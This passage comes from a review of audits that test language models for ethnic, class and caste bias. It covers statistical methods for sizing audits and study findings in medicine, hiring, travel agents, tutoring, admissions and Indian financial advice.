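Here s is the standard deviation of the differences between the two cues, with one difference per case, and n is the number of cases. The 2.80 is the sum of 1.96, for the threshold, and 0.84, for the chance of detection. With 50 cases and an s of 0.3 points, the audit would usually detect a gap of 0.12 points.

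For an equivalence test, the auditor chooses a margin, such as half a point, below which a gap would not matter. The groups are equivalent within that margin if the 90% interval for the gap lies entirely between minus the margin and plus the margin. The interval is 90% because the procedure combines two one-sided tests, each at 5%. For example, an interval from −0.08 to 0.04 shows equivalence within 0.1 points but not within 0.05. The auditor should choose the margin before seeing the results, since a wide enough margin makes almost any two groups equivalent.

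### An audit of pain treatment

Young and Matthews used all of these methods to test whether language models show a disparity found in research on human doctors, in which patients from racial and ethnic minorities receive less pain treatment than White patients.

In their first study, the researchers gave six cases of acute pain to four models that anyone can download. In their second, they tested 24 configurations of 17 models, including GPT-4.1 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, on the same six cases, and 17 of those configurations on 50 cases from Q-Pain, a public collection written by a clinician. The models rated the patient's pain from 0 to 10 and decided on treatment. For the six cases, the researchers recorded whether the model recommended a strong opioid, and for Q-Pain, whether it offered an opioid and whether it chose the higher of two doses. The prompt either stated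 the patient's race and sex or gave only a name, although pronouns in the Q-Pain cases still revealed sex.

The first version of the cases included the patient's own pain rating. In a pilot, two of the four models repeated that rating every time, which would have guaranteed a null result. The researchers replaced the rating with a description of how the patient behaved.

The p-values come from a *sign-flip test*. If identity has no effect, each case's difference is as likely to be positive as negative, so the test compares the observed average with the averages obtained by flipping the signs of the differences. Six cases allow only 64 combinations of signs, so the smallest possible p-value is 2/64, or 0.031. With seven groups compared with White men, Holm's correction requires the lowest p-value to be at most 0.0071. No result from the six cases could have met that threshold, however consistent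 it was, so the evidence comes mainly from the 50 Q-Pain cases.

Of 1,386 comparisons in the second study, 25 had a p-value below 0.05, but none remained significant after the Benjamini–Hochberg correction. Six remained significant when the researchers instead applied Holm's correction separately for each configuration, outcome and type of cue. All six favoured Black patients over White men, and all came from prompts that stated race. Four showed higher pain ratings, by 0.15 to 0.17 points, and two showed more frequent opioid offers, by about 10 percentage points.

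When prompts stated the patient's race, the average pain rating was higher for Black than for White patients in 15 of 17 configurations, but the median difference was only 0.03 points. When prompts used names instead, the average was higher for Black patients in 12 of 17. These counts are weaker evidence than they look, because models trained on similar data may share the same tendencies.

The equivalence tests used margins of one point for pain and ten percentage points for treatment. The pain margin was half the change that patients with chronic pain regard as important. The researchers considered this margin wide for a test of bias, so they also tried narrower ones. The table shows the results for the 238 Q-Pain comparisons on each outcome.

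| Outcome | Equivalent within the main margin | Equivalent within a narrower margin | Margin that covers every comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pain rating | 238 (1 point) | 237 (0.25 points) | 0.253 points |
| Opioid offered | 229 (10 percentage points) | 170 (5 percentage points) | 16.3 percentage points |
| Higher dose | 222 (10 percentage points) | 118 (5 percentage points) | 15.7 percentage points |

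The evidence of equal treatment is strong for pain ratings and weaker for opioid recommendations. The first study had only six cases and could not rule out differences of about 20 percentage points in strong-opioid recommendations.

Some of the equivalence also arose because the outcomes had little room to vary. Nine of the 17 configurations offered White men an opioid at least 95% of the time, so they could hardly have offered one more often to any other group. In the first study, Llama 3.2 3B gave each case one fixed pain rating, whatever the patient's identity.

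Answers differed far more between models than between patient groups. For White men in the Q-Pain cases with race stated, the share of answers recommending the higher dose ranged from 6% for Gemma 3 12B to 93% for Llama 3.2 3B. Turning on reasoning raised DeepSeek's average pain ratings on these cases by 0.35 to 0.38 points, more than twice the largest difference between groups. The hospital's choice of model could matter much more for a patient than the model's response to the patient's race.

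The study has important limits. The researchers did not register a plan, and they finalized their hypotheses only after seeing the first study's results. They used a single wording for each set of cases and asked for short answers in a fixed format, which may hide differences that longer advice would reveal. They did not check whether the models associated the names with the intended groups. The clinician recommended offering the low dose in all 50 Q-Pain cases, so these cases cannot show whether a model gives opioids to some groups when it should withhold them.

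### Choosing the size of an audit

For a yes-or-no decision, the variance between answers to the same prompt is p × (1 − p), which is half the floor. Miller's formula then becomes a simple rule for the number of cases:

n = 7.84 × (ω² + average floor / K) / gap²

The 7.84 is 2.80 squared. The table uses the 8.7% floor that Bellibatlu and colleagues measured for their main model and assumes this floor is the same under both cues. It also assumes that the true gap typically varies by ten percentage points between cases, so ω² is 0.01. The number of requests in brackets covers both cues.

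| Smallest gap to detect | Cases with one answer per prompt | Cases with five answers per prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 5 percentage points | 305 (610) | 86 (860) |
| 3 percentage points | 845 (1,690) | 239 (2,390) |
| 1 percentage point | 7,605 (15,210) | 2,149 (21,490) |

One answer per prompt requires the fewest requests. Five answers make sense if good cases are hard to write, or if the auditor also wants to measure the floor. An auditor can choose the size as follows:

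1. **Decide what matters.** Choose the main comparison and the smallest gap that would be worth reporting.
2. **Run a pilot.** Send each prompt at least five times under both cues, and estimate the floors and ω² from the answers. A handful of cases is not enough. An early test by Bellibatlu and colleagues with four cases gave a floor of 13.6% instead of 8.7%.
3. **Calculate the number of cases.** If the provider supports seeds, the pilot can also show whether sharing them reduces the variance and allows a smaller audit.
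4. **Allow for other tests.** Seven comparisons with a strict correction need about 1.6 times as many cases as one. Showing that a gap is smaller than a given margin takes about a tenth more cases than detecting a gap of that size, provided that the true gap is zero.
5. **Spread the names.** Use a different pair of names for each case as far as the list allows, so that adding cases also adds names.
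6. **Fix the number in advance.** An auditor who keeps adding cases until the result becomes significant will find a gap too often, even in a model that has none.

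## What audits have found about ethnicity

Audits have found ethnic gaps in both directions. When a prompt gave little more than a name, models tended to suggest lower prices and salaries for people with Black names. When it contained a complete application, they more often treated the groups alike or slightly favoured minorities. Many of the gaps are small, and some findings contradict each other.

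### Advice to users

*What's in a Name?* (Salinas, Haim and Nyarko, 2025), one of the earlier tests of advice, used a version of GPT-4 from November 2023. The researchers wrote 42 requests for advice about a named person, such as how much to offer first for a bicycle the person is selling, what starting salary to offer them, or how likely they are to win an election or a chess match. They put 40 different names into each request and sent every combination 100 times, which produced 168,000 answers.

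When the prompt gave no further details, GPT-4 suggested much lower offers for bicycles and cars if the seller had a Black name. Across all the scenarios except sport, names associated with Black women led to the worst outcomes for the person named. In the basketball scenario, the model favoured players with Black names. Five other models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3 70B, gave similar results.

The requests don't state the user's ethnicity. A low opening offer may help the user at the expense of the seller, who never sees the conversation. The test therefore works like a third-person audit, even though the requests ask for advice.

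Salinas and colleagues wrote each request at three levels of detail. The first gave only the name, the second added a description, such as the bicycle's make and year, and the third added a number to start from, such as its listed value of $500. With the number, the suggested offers were practically the same for every group, and most gaps in the other scenarios closed as well. The description alone had mixed effects. For a house, it created a racial gap that was absent when the request gave only the name. Some of GPT-4's answers in this case included the assumption that the White seller lived in a neighbourhood with higher prices per square foot.

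Part of the gap in offers may reflect class. The researchers designed the purchase requests to bring out stereotypes about socio-economic status and chose the names that people most reliably associate with one race. Gaddis showed that the most recognisable Black names tend to come from less educated families.

In *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk*, Kearney, Binns and Gal (2025) ran a first-person audit that used past conversation as the cue. They took 8,011 conversations between chatbots and 1,396 people who had reported their own ethnicity. They added questions about health, law, politics, government benefits and pay to the end of each conversation, then gave it to Llama 3 70B and Qwen3 32B. The questions were worded the same for everyone, and the right answer did not depend on who was asking.

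Kearney and colleagues distinguish between *sensitivity* and *bias*. Sensitivity is the share of questions on which the answers to two groups differ significantly, in either direction. Bias is a consistent difference across all the questions on one subject. Suppose a model tells Black users to see a doctor more often than White users for half of the symptoms, and less often by the same amount for the other half. Its sensitivity could be 100% even though its bias is zero. High sensitivity can still be harmful in this case, because Black and White users with the same symptom would get different advice.

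On the medical questions, Llama 3's answers to Black and White users differed by a statistically significant amount in just under half of the cases, compared with about 5% expected by chance. With thousands of conversations, however, even a tiny difference can be statistically significant, so this high rate does not mean that the advice changed much. The table shows the consistent differences.

| Subject | Answers compared with those to White users |
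|---|---|
| Pay | Both models recommended lower salaries to non-White users, by just over $400 at most |
| Health | Both models tended to tell non-White users to seek medical attention more often, but users of mixed ethnicity less often |
| Law | Qwen3 gave Black users more answers that favoured their side of a dispute, and users of mixed ethnicity fewer; Llama 3 showed no consistent ethnic difference |
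| Politics | Both models gave Hispanic users more liberal answers and Black users more conservative ones |

These differences may come from what people talked about. Kearney and colleagues controlled for the type of conversation (for example, whether the participant had been asked to discuss something controversial) but not for its exact topic. Neplenbroek and colleagues later found that the topic was the best predictor of a model's advice. Most of the Black participants in Kearney and colleagues' study came from Africa, so the results may not apply to Black Americans. When Eloundou and colleagues changed only the user's name in real prompts, they found no significant differences between ChatGPT's answers to Black and White users.

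### Job, loan and university applications

Gaebler, Goel and colleagues (2024), in *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions*, used real applications for teaching jobs in a large Texas school district, obtained through a public records request. They kept the 801 applicants who had sent a résumé and recorded a video interview. They made eight versions of each application, one for each combination of two genders and four ethnic groups, by changing the name, the pronouns and other signs of identity. They then gave eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral the job requirements, the résumé and a transcript of the interview. Each model summarised the candidate's qualifications and gave a rating from 1 ("definitely do not hire") to 5 ("definitely hire").

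The models generally rated the Black, Hispanic and Asian versions moderately higher than the White ones, with smaller gaps in Mistral's models. GPT-3.5 showed the same pattern when the researchers reworded the prompt, left out the interview or told the model to follow federal guidelines against discrimination. The audit of 11 models mentioned earlier later extended this one, and the Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative's *The Complexities of Auditing Large Language Models* describes the gaps as often just a few percentage points.

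Before changing any names, Gaebler and colleagues compared GPT-3.5's ratings of the real candidates. If only a 5 counted as a pass, Black and Hispanic candidates passed more often than White candidates. If a 4 was enough, White candidates passed more often, and with a cutoff of 3 the rates were nearly equal. These comparisons were imprecise and, unlike the matched versions, did not hold qualifications constant.

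Arcuschin and colleagues automated the search for biases. In their system, a language model reads a few applications and suggests features that might affect the decision, such as the applicant's ethnicity or a formal writing style. For each feature, it then writes two versions of each application that differ in that feature. The system compares the decisions with McNemar's test and corrects for the number of features. Besides the hiring test described earlier, they ran it on 2,500 invented loan applications and 1,500 invented university applications.

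The paper reports 21 significant effects of race or ethnicity across the three tasks and six of the models, all in favour of the minority group. The effects ranged from about 2 to 6 percentage points. Claude Sonnet 4, for example, approved loans 6 points more often for applicants from ethnic minorities, and the two Gemma 3 models admitted students with White-sounding names about 5 points less often than others. The count of 21 overstates the evidence because the system often tested one idea in several forms. For example, three of the effects are GPT-4.1 favouring Black job applicants under slightly different cues.

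None of these models regularly gave ethnicity as a reason for its decision, partly because the system discards any effect that the model cites in more than 30% of the cases where its decision changed. Grok 4.1 Fast often exceeded this limit. It cited one race-related feature in 67.5% of its ordinary answers, compared with 6% for GPT-4.1. The audit therefore shows that a model's reasoning can omit a factor that changed the decision, but not how often this happens. The discarded effects may have favoured either group.

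In *Measuring gender and racial biases in large language models* (2025), An, Huang and colleagues had models including GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o score about 361,000 invented résumés from 0 to 100, using names that signalled the applicant's gender and race. According to the researchers' summary, VoxDev's *AI in hiring*, the models favoured women and disadvantaged Black men, even when qualifications were identical.

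*Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval* (Wilson and Caliskan, 2024) tested *embedding models*, which turn a text into a list of numbers so that a program can find the résumés that most closely match a job description. Brookings' *Gender, race, and intersectional bias in AI resume screening* reports significant discrimination by some of these models, especially against Black men.

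### Medicine

*AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* summarises a medical audit that Omar, Soffer and colleagues published in *Nature Medicine* in April 2025. Nine models gave more than 1.7 million answers about 1,000 emergency cases. Each case appeared in 32 versions with the same medical details. One version had no label, and the other 31 described the patient's ethnicity, income, housing or other characteristics.

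All nine models directed patients labelled as Black, unhoused or LGBTQIA+ to urgent care, invasive procedures or mental health assessments more often than the reference group. Neither clinical reasoning nor medical guidelines supported these differences. The extra care can harm patients, though it may look like an improvement because research on human doctors has found that Black patients receive less treatment for pain. An unneeded invasive procedure carries risks, and an unnecessary mental health assessment can suggest that the doctor doubts the patient's symptoms.

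Omar, Agbareia and colleagues (2025) repeated the test on GPT-5 in *New Model, Old Risks?*, using 500 cases and 32 labels. GPT-5's decisions varied with the label at least as much as GPT-4o's, and apparently more on several measures. This comparison combines all the labels, so it does not show whether the treatment of Black patients changed.

The audits of pain treatment and triage described earlier found no ethnic differences that remained significant after full correction. The pain treatment audit used 50 cases and the triage audit used 12, so they could have missed effects that would be detectable with 1,000. They also tested different models, and pain treatment is a different decision from whether to send a patient to urgent care.

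### Emotional tone

In *Veracity labels flip the emotional tone of language models*, AlDahoul, Tan and Zaki (2026) told four models (GPT-5.4 mini, Claude Haiku 4.5, Llama 4 Scout and Nemotron 3 Nano) to pretend to be a person of a given age, race and gender. Each model read a news headline and rated that person's reaction on six scales, such as happy to unhappy and calm to angry. The persona was a role for the model to play, not a description of the user or of someone the model was judging.

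The researchers used 300 true and 300 false headlines, and showed each one with and without a note that it was confirmed true or false. Of the 92 usable comparisons between Black and White personas, 84 were significant, and in 82 of those the models gave the Black personas more negative reactions. The two exceptions came from Claude, after a note that the headline was false. Asian personas also mostly got more negative reactions than White ones, but less consistently.

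AlDahoul and colleagues found that the gap in ratings between Black and White personas was almost the same whether or not the headlines concerned race, immigration or policing. They tested this because such headlines might lead a model to portray a Black reader as more troubled. On the 558 headlines about other topics, the median odds ratio was 0.59, so the odds of a more positive rating were about 0.6 times as high for a Black persona as for a White one. On the 42 headlines about race, immigration or policing, it was 0.61.

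These results show what the models associate with a racial label, which matters for services in which a chatbot plays a character, but they do not show that the models would answer a Black user in a more negative tone. The explicit label may have strengthened the effect, since Lutz and colleagues found that labels produce more stereotyped self-descriptions than names do. Hofmann and colleagues got positive adjectives from GPT-4 when they named the group, but that does not contradict this result, because a model can describe a group in flattering words and still portray its members as angry or afraid.

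### Other groups and other countries

There is little evidence about groups other than Black and White Americans. *Evaluating and addressing demographic disparities in medical large language models* reviews 24 studies from 2021 to 2024. Most of them came from the United States, and some tested only gender. The next section covers research on caste.

Results for Asian people depend on the task. Gaebler and colleagues found slightly higher ratings for Asian than for White applicants. Lukk found that models rated Asian claimants higher but ranked them lower. Results for Hispanic people are also mixed. Few audits include Arab or Native American people.

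In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) took 2,484 résumés from a public collection and made 12 versions of each, one for every combination of two genders and six ethnic groups. Five models then estimated a salary for every version. When the researchers ranked the versions by salary, those for Asian candidates ranked highest on average, and those for White and Native American candidates ranked lowest.

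This order may not reflect ethnicity alone, because the résumés for each group also listed different affiliations. The Arab, Asian and Hispanic versions also mentioned a language, which an employer might value. In a check on 504 versions, four of the models recognised these three groups and the Black versions almost every time. They identified only 48% of the Native American versions and 8% of the White ones, mostly because they answered that they could not tell. The two lowest-paid groups were also the two that the models recognised least often, so the models may have been responding to any clear sign of a minority background.

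*Potential to perpetuate social biases in health care* (Liu, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) audited three Chinese models: Qwen-turbo, Baichuan2-turbo and a small version of Ernie. The models suggested diagnoses and treatments for 19 patients. The researchers described each patient as Han, China's majority group, in some versions and as belonging to an ethnic minority in others. They also varied the patient's sex, education, income and insurance, which made 32 versions of each case. They sent each version to each model 25 times, for a total of 45,600 answers.

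The models recommended sending minority patients to another hospital 1.1 percentage points more often than Han patients. Liu and colleagues consider such referrals a possible sign of refusing treatment. However, when the patient came from a minority, the models' top three diagnoses were more likely to include the experts' first choice. The differences in referrals followed no consistent pattern across the 19 cases. The statistical test also treated repeated answers as independent, so it probably exaggerated the evidence for the 1.1-point gap. The study combined all of China's minorities into one category, so it cannot show whether the models treat, for example, Uyghur and Zhuang patients differently.

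### Why the studies disagree

Researchers have tested GPT-3.5 for hiring bias many times, with conflicting results. *You Gotta be a Doctor, Lin* (Nghiem, Prindle and colleagues, 2024) used 320 first names to test hiring choices and salaries on GPT-3.5 and Llama 3 70B. It found a preference for White women's names and salary differences of up to 5% between groups.

| Audit | Task | Result |
|---|---|---|
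| Gao and colleagues | Decide from a short profile whether to arrange a telephone screening | White-sounding names favoured by 2.1 percentage points |
| Nghiem and colleagues | Choose whom to hire and suggest a salary | White women's names preferred |
| An and colleagues | Score an invented résumé from 0 to 100 | Women favoured, Black men disadvantaged |
| Gaebler and colleagues | Rate a full application from 1 to 5 | Black, Hispanic and Asian candidates rated higher than White ones |

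The findings probably conflict partly because the prompts contain different amounts of information. The best evidence comes from Salinas and colleagues, who changed only the level of detail and found that most gaps closed when the prompt included a relevant number. A name may likewise have more influence in a short profile than in a full application. But the level of detail can explain only why a gap shrinks, not why it reverses. Gaebler and colleagues suggest that the final stage of training, in which developers adjust a model to give more desirable answers, may leave traces of bias. Testing this would require comparing the same model before and after that stage.

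Averaging over gender can also hide opposite effects on men and women. Gaebler and colleagues report a single figure for Black candidates of both genders, while An and colleagues found a disadvantage for Black men. If a model raises the scores of Black women by more than it lowers those of Black men, the average for Black candidates goes up. Auditors should therefore report results for each combination of ethnicity and gender separately.

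Some differences come from the models themselves. For each model, Keita and colleagues compared the salary estimates for every pair of ethnic groups, separately for men and women. When the model played an ordinary recruiter, 19 of the 30 comparisons were significant for GPT-3.5, 17 for GPT-4o mini, 16 for DeepSeek, 5 for Mistral and none for Llama. However, Mistral ran at temperature 0 while the others ran at 0.5. Kearney and colleagues found that on legal questions, the groups that Llama 3 favoured tended to be those that Qwen3 disfavoured (a correlation of −0.52 across all the identities they tested). Newer versions of a model can also reverse an earlier gap, as a later section explains.

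The choice of cue also affects the results. Kearney and colleagues found the lower salaries after real conversations, and Tonneau and colleagues showed that changing the cue can reverse a small gap on the same questions. A study that uses names and finds no gap therefore does not contradict these findings.

Effect sizes can also cause confusion. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025) reports that one Gemini setting penalised Black men applying for a human resources job by 1.3 standard deviations, which is conventionally a very large effect. How many points that represents on the rating scale of 1 to 100 depends on how much the model's ratings vary. When a model gives nearly the same rating every time, the standard deviation is tiny, so even a moderate difference in points produces a very large effect size. The paper partly explains its highest values, which exceed 2, in this way. It also describes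 the result for Black men as exploratory, with no correction for the number of tests.

Other conflicts remain unexplained. Geiger and colleagues point to two résumé studies that used the same June 2023 version of GPT-3.5. One found extensive racial and gender bias, and the other found neither. Salinas and colleagues suggest that the second study, by Veldanda and colleagues, missed a gap because it recorded only yes-or-no answers. That is possible, but Gao and colleagues detected their small gap with yes-or-no answers from 24,024 pairs, so the number of pairs may matter more than the type of answer recorded.

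Vohra and Ravikiran found no significant ethnic gap in hiring or lending, while Arcuschin and colleagues found several. The two audits used different models and different applications, and either could explain the disagreement. An auditor could test this by running both sets of applications on one open-weight model, with the same names and question. If a gap appeared with only one set, the applications would be the likely cause. Otherwise, the models or the wording of the question would be more likely.

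## What audits have found about income and class

Models tend to recommend more expensive products and more prestigious universities to richer users than to poorer users who ask for the same advice, and to give the richer users more complex explanations. When models decide on university applications, however, they tend to favour applicants from poorer backgrounds. Nearly all of these audits state the person's class or give details that reveal it, so the results do not depend on what a model infers from a name.

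### Agents that choose for the user

*Et Tu, Brute?* (Priyanshu, Vijay and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models as *agents*, which can search, open files and act on a user's behalf. The models recommended flights, health insurance and doctoral programmes in computer science to 32 invented users, all called Alex, who covered every combination of five attributes with two levels each.

| Attribute | One level | Other level |
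|---|---|---|
| Finances | High net worth | Living from one pay cheque to the next |
| Employment | Executive or senior professional | Hourly or entry-level worker |
| Health | No chronic condition | At least one chronic condition |
| Life events | Stable | Recent disruption |
| Neighbourhood | High income | Low income |

The agent searched a fixed catalogue of 200 flights between Denver and Chicago, priced from $91 to $883, and recommended five. For each user, the researchers averaged the prices of the recommended options. The gap is the average for the 16 users with high net worth minus the average for the 16 without. Each wealthy user has a counterpart who shares the other four attributes, so the researchers could apply a sign-flip test to 16 matched pairs.

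The researchers ran about 325,000 trials, varying the request and how the agent could learn about the user. In the main condition, the agent could look up any of the five attributes in a profile but did not have to. Twelve of the 13 models looked up the user's finances in at least 87% of trials.

Eight models recommended significantly more expensive options to wealthy users in every domain with usable results. The table shows the gaps for six of the 13.

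| Model | Flight | Insurance, per month | Doctoral programme, per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | $198 | $284 | $3,467 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | $177 | $217 | Unusable |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | $176 | $151 | $2,406 |
| GPT-5 | $107 | $191 | $1,061 |
| GPT-5.5 | $92 | $122 | $763 |
| GPT-5-nano | $13 | $56 | $1,622 |

Gemini 2.5 Flash recommended too many programmes that were not in the catalogue. GPT-5-nano usually looked up the user's finances but hardly used them when choosing flights, so an agent can have this information without acting on it.

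Compared with agents that had no information about the user, agents with access to personal information recommended wealthy users flights that cost $85 more and poor users flights that cost $51 less. For insurance, they recommended wealthy users options that cost $172 more a month and poor users options that cost $14 less, though the $14 could be random variation. Most of the gap came from steering wealthy users towards expensive options.

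### When the user asks for the cheapest option

A wealthy traveller may well prefer a more comfortable seat, so an agent that recommends different flights to richer and poorer users after a neutral request could be tailoring its answers usefully. Priyanshu and colleagues therefore compared four requests: any flight, the cheapest flight, the most comfortable flight, and a flight under $200. If two users both ask for the cheapest flight, their wealth gives the agent no reason to recommend different ones.

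When users asked for the cheapest flight, Gemini 2.5 Flash recommended flights averaging $336 to wealthy users and $128 to poor users. That $208 gap is larger than the model's average gap across all four requests. On this request, the gap was only $21 for GPT-5 and $20 for Claude Opus 4.8.

The model with the largest overall gap therefore mostly followed the instruction when given one. The $198 for Opus is an average over the four requests, so if the $200 limit brought its gap close to zero, the gaps for the neutral and comfort requests must average nearly $390. This is a strong response to wealth, but it occurs on requests where the right answer is debatable.

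The averages also cover all five recommendations, so they do not show whether the cheapest flight came first. But the flights recommended to poor users averaged $128, so the catalogue had enough cheap flights to fill all five places for everyone.

A limit of $200 nearly removed the gap for most of the more capable models, though not for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Part of this reduction is arithmetic, because the cheapest flight cost $91 and a model that stays within the limit cannot produce a gap above $109. Still, a user who wants to save money seems safer giving a price limit than asking for the "cheapest" flight.

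### Wealth in emails, and attributes the agent cannot see

In other trials, the agent had no profile but could read an inbox of ten invented emails, two for each attribute. The subject lines were the same for rich and poor users. The email titled "Your Annual Tax Filing" mentioned capital gains of $847,000 for a rich user and wages of $31,400 for a poor one.

When agents saw only the subject lines, no model showed a significant gap. When they could open all ten emails, the flight gap averaged about a third of what it was with the profile. Some models had larger gaps when they could open only two emails. The gap was $248 with two emails and $59 with the full inbox for Opus, and $175 and $91 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Gemini opened both financial emails in 97% of the two-email trials, so it read nothing else that might have weakened the impression of wealth or poverty.

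The researchers also imitated privacy settings by blocking one attribute in the profile at a time. With finances blocked, every model's flight gap fell to between −$11 and $17. Blocking employment did not remove the gap and sometimes widened it, as when GPT-5.5's insurance gap rose from $122 to $171 a month. Priyanshu and colleagues suggest that agents give more weight to the remaining signs of wealth when one is missing.

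The gap is near zero with finances blocked because the study's design makes the other four attributes equally common among the wealthy and poor users. An agent that cannot see finances therefore cannot tell the two groups apart. Real people's jobs, neighbourhoods and incomes tend to be related, so hiding a real user's income could leave much of the gap in place. The size of the remaining gap cannot be measured with these 32 personas.

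### Restaurants and a stated budget

Chen, Weng and Moro (2026), in *Large language models create an uneven informational layer over cities*, tested tailoring by giving every user the same budget. They asked five models for restaurants in 304 neighbourhoods of Boston, New York, Chicago, Houston and San Francisco. Their 320 user profiles combined five income brackets with age, sex and whether the user lived nearby or was visiting.

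In one version of the test, each model chose ten restaurants from a list of 100 real ones, and the list was the same for every user in a neighbourhood. Customers spent 116.8% more per transaction at the restaurants chosen for users with household incomes above $200,000 than at those chosen for users with incomes below $25,000. The restaurants chosen for the richest users also received 36.8% fewer visits.

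The researchers then repeated the test with the same budget in every prompt, high enough to cover most of the restaurants. The richest users still got restaurants that cost $13.30 more per transaction than those the poorest users got. Because the first result is a percentage and the second is in dollars, it is unclear how much of the difference the budget removed.

Chen and colleagues describe the remaining difference as bias because it reflects the models' assumptions about what richer and poorer people like. A wrong assumption could keep a poorer user from finding a restaurant they would enjoy and could afford. The case for calling this bias is weaker than for the $208 gap in flights, where the agent acted against an explicit request.

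### Explanations for richer and poorer students

*Compounding Disadvantage* (Gupta, Patil and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models explain mathematics and science differently to students from different backgrounds. The study used GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, GPT-OSS 20B and Qwen 2.5 32B, with profiles of 100 invented students from India and 100 from the United States. Each profile stated the student's income (high, middle or low) and details such as gender, disability, type of college, and caste or race.

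The models explained set problems, and the researchers measured the reading level of each explanation with three standard formulas. On problems from India's engineering entrance examination, GPT-4o-mini's explanations averaged a US grade level of 11.11 for high-income Indian students and 10.68 for low-income ones (d = 0.21). For American students, the averages were 11.23 and 10.62 (d = 0.30).

In another task, the models chose among five solved problems of increasing difficulty. The largest income effect in the study (d = 0.81, for Qwen with Indian profiles) came from a version of this task that told the model to play the student, so it reflects what the model associates with poorer students more than how it would teach them. Income had a significant effect in all four models, while caste and race mostly did not after correction for the number of tests.

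The 100 profiles from each country are a sample drawn from about 5,000 possible combinations. The researchers roughly balanced the profiles, but the high-income and low-income students are not exact matched pairs, so some of the difference between the two groups could come from other details in the profiles.

Qwen explained a problem about a lamp and a capacitor at a reading level of 18.66 for a high-income student at an elite college and 8.42 for a disabled, low-income student from a rural area. The simpler explanation used much of its limited length on basic concepts and broke off partway through the calculation, a disadvantage that reading level doesn't measure.

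But the complex one mistakenly subtracts the lamp's 100 volts from the supply's 200 volts and gets 100 volts across the capacitor, when the correct figure is about 173.

Indian students schooled in Hindi or a regional language also got simpler explanations. This may be partly reasonable, since plainer English may help some of them, but a low income gives no similar reason to simplify.

### Advice on where to study

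*Where Should I Study?* (Shailya, Mishra and colleagues, 2025) used prompts in which a user asked for three universities where they had "a good chance of acceptance" for a master's degree. The 360 user profiles covered 40 nationalities, three genders and three levels of financial background. The basic prompt did not include grades.

The researchers scored each university by its place in a world ranking:

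reputation = (1200 − rank) / 1199

The top university scores 1, and any university outside the first 1,200 scores 0. All three models recommended less prestigious universities to poorer students.

| Model | High class | Moderate class | Low class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 0.96 | 0.67 | 0.57 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Gemma 7B | 0.65 | 0.57 | 0.55 |

Mistral's average for the high class corresponds to a rank of about 44, and its average for the low class to a rank of about 513. A mix of famous and unranked universities could also produce the low-class average, so that figure does not mean that poorer students typically heard about universities near rank 500.

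The prompt asked about the chance of acceptance, not cost. A student with little money may need a cheaper university or one closer to home, but prestigious universities may offer scholarships. Shailya and colleagues describe the models' behaviour as "digital gatekeeping", because it removes options before the student has considered them.

### Decisions on university applications

Models acting as admissions officers showed the opposite tendency. Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2025), in *'Rich Dad, Poor Lad'*, created 30,000 invented applicants to US universities and had four small models admit or reject them at 60 institutions. Each profile contained grades, test scores, activities and four signs of class: the family's postcode, a public or private school, eligibility for a fee waiver, and whether the applicant would be the first in the family to attend college.

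The researchers made class correlate with academic results, as it does among real applicants, and then used a regression to compare applicants with similar results. No two applications differed only in class, so this was not a matched-prompt audit.

All the models that admitted a meaningful number of applicants favoured those with a fee waiver and those who were the first in their family to go to college. When the prompt included the university's acceptance rate, Mistral's odds of admitting an applicant (the chance of admission divided by the chance of rejection) were 2.42 times as high if the applicant had a fee waiver. That would raise a 20% chance of admission to about 38%. At highly selective universities, Gemma 2 admitted 27% of the strongest applicants from the lowest fifth by class, more than four times its rate for equally strong applicants from the highest fifth.

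The less direct signs of class had small effects in the opposite direction. When postcodes were divided into fifths by income, each step up raised the odds of admission by 3% to 8%, and the models slightly preferred applicants from private schools. These effects may reflect academic results rather than a preference for wealth, because the regression adjusted for results only in five broad bands, and richer applicants within a band probably had slightly better results. The broad bands cannot explain the leniency towards poorer applicants, because they would make the models look less lenient than they were.

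When the models had to justify their decisions in up to five sentences, some changed their answers, turning rejections into admissions more often for poorer applicants than for richer ones. The paper's summary describes this as an amplified preference for poorer applicants, but in the regression, the advantage of having a fee waiver or being the first in the family to attend college generally shrank. So requiring explanations can help particular poor applicants while weakening the overall link between class and admission.

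Whether this leniency is fair depends partly on values. US universities often take an applicant's circumstances into account, and equal grades may represent a greater achievement for someone with fewer advantages. But Nghiem and colleagues warn that the models sometimes rejected strong applicants who showed no sign of hardship, which goes beyond what admissions guidelines recommend.

### Financial advice and caste

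Caste is a hereditary social rank, distinct from class but closely linked to it in India. Official categories include the Scheduled Castes (long treated as "untouchable"), the Scheduled Tribes (Indigenous communities), the Other Backward Classes, and the General category, which covers everyone else.

*The Indian Financial Automated Advice Bias (IFAAB) Dataset* (Mahajan, 2026) collected 31,734 answers from GPT-4o to requests for financial advice from invented Indian users. The prompts varied the user's gender, education and employment, and some added caste or district. They did not state how much money the user had. The model had to give advice and estimate the user's wealth, income and savings before and after following it.

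After the advice, the estimated total was 114,000 rupees lower for Scheduled Caste users than for General users, 113,100 lower for Scheduled Tribe users, and 72,600 lower for Other Backward Class users. The model treated users who gave no caste much like General users.

Most of these differences came from the model's guesses about what users already had before the advice. For Scheduled Caste users, that guess accounted for 87,500 rupees, about three-quarters of the gap with General users. The other 26,500 rupees came from a smaller projected gain. The guesses may match real averages, and Mahajan notes that the model's estimates broadly follow patterns in Indian survey data. An adviser should still ask what a client earns instead of inferring it from caste.

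A few very large guesses can also dominate the averages. Among users whose prompts did not mention caste or district, men started with 60.1% more than women on average, but the median for men was 8% higher. Wealth estimates for General users varied just as widely, so the average caste gaps may exaggerate the difference between typical users.

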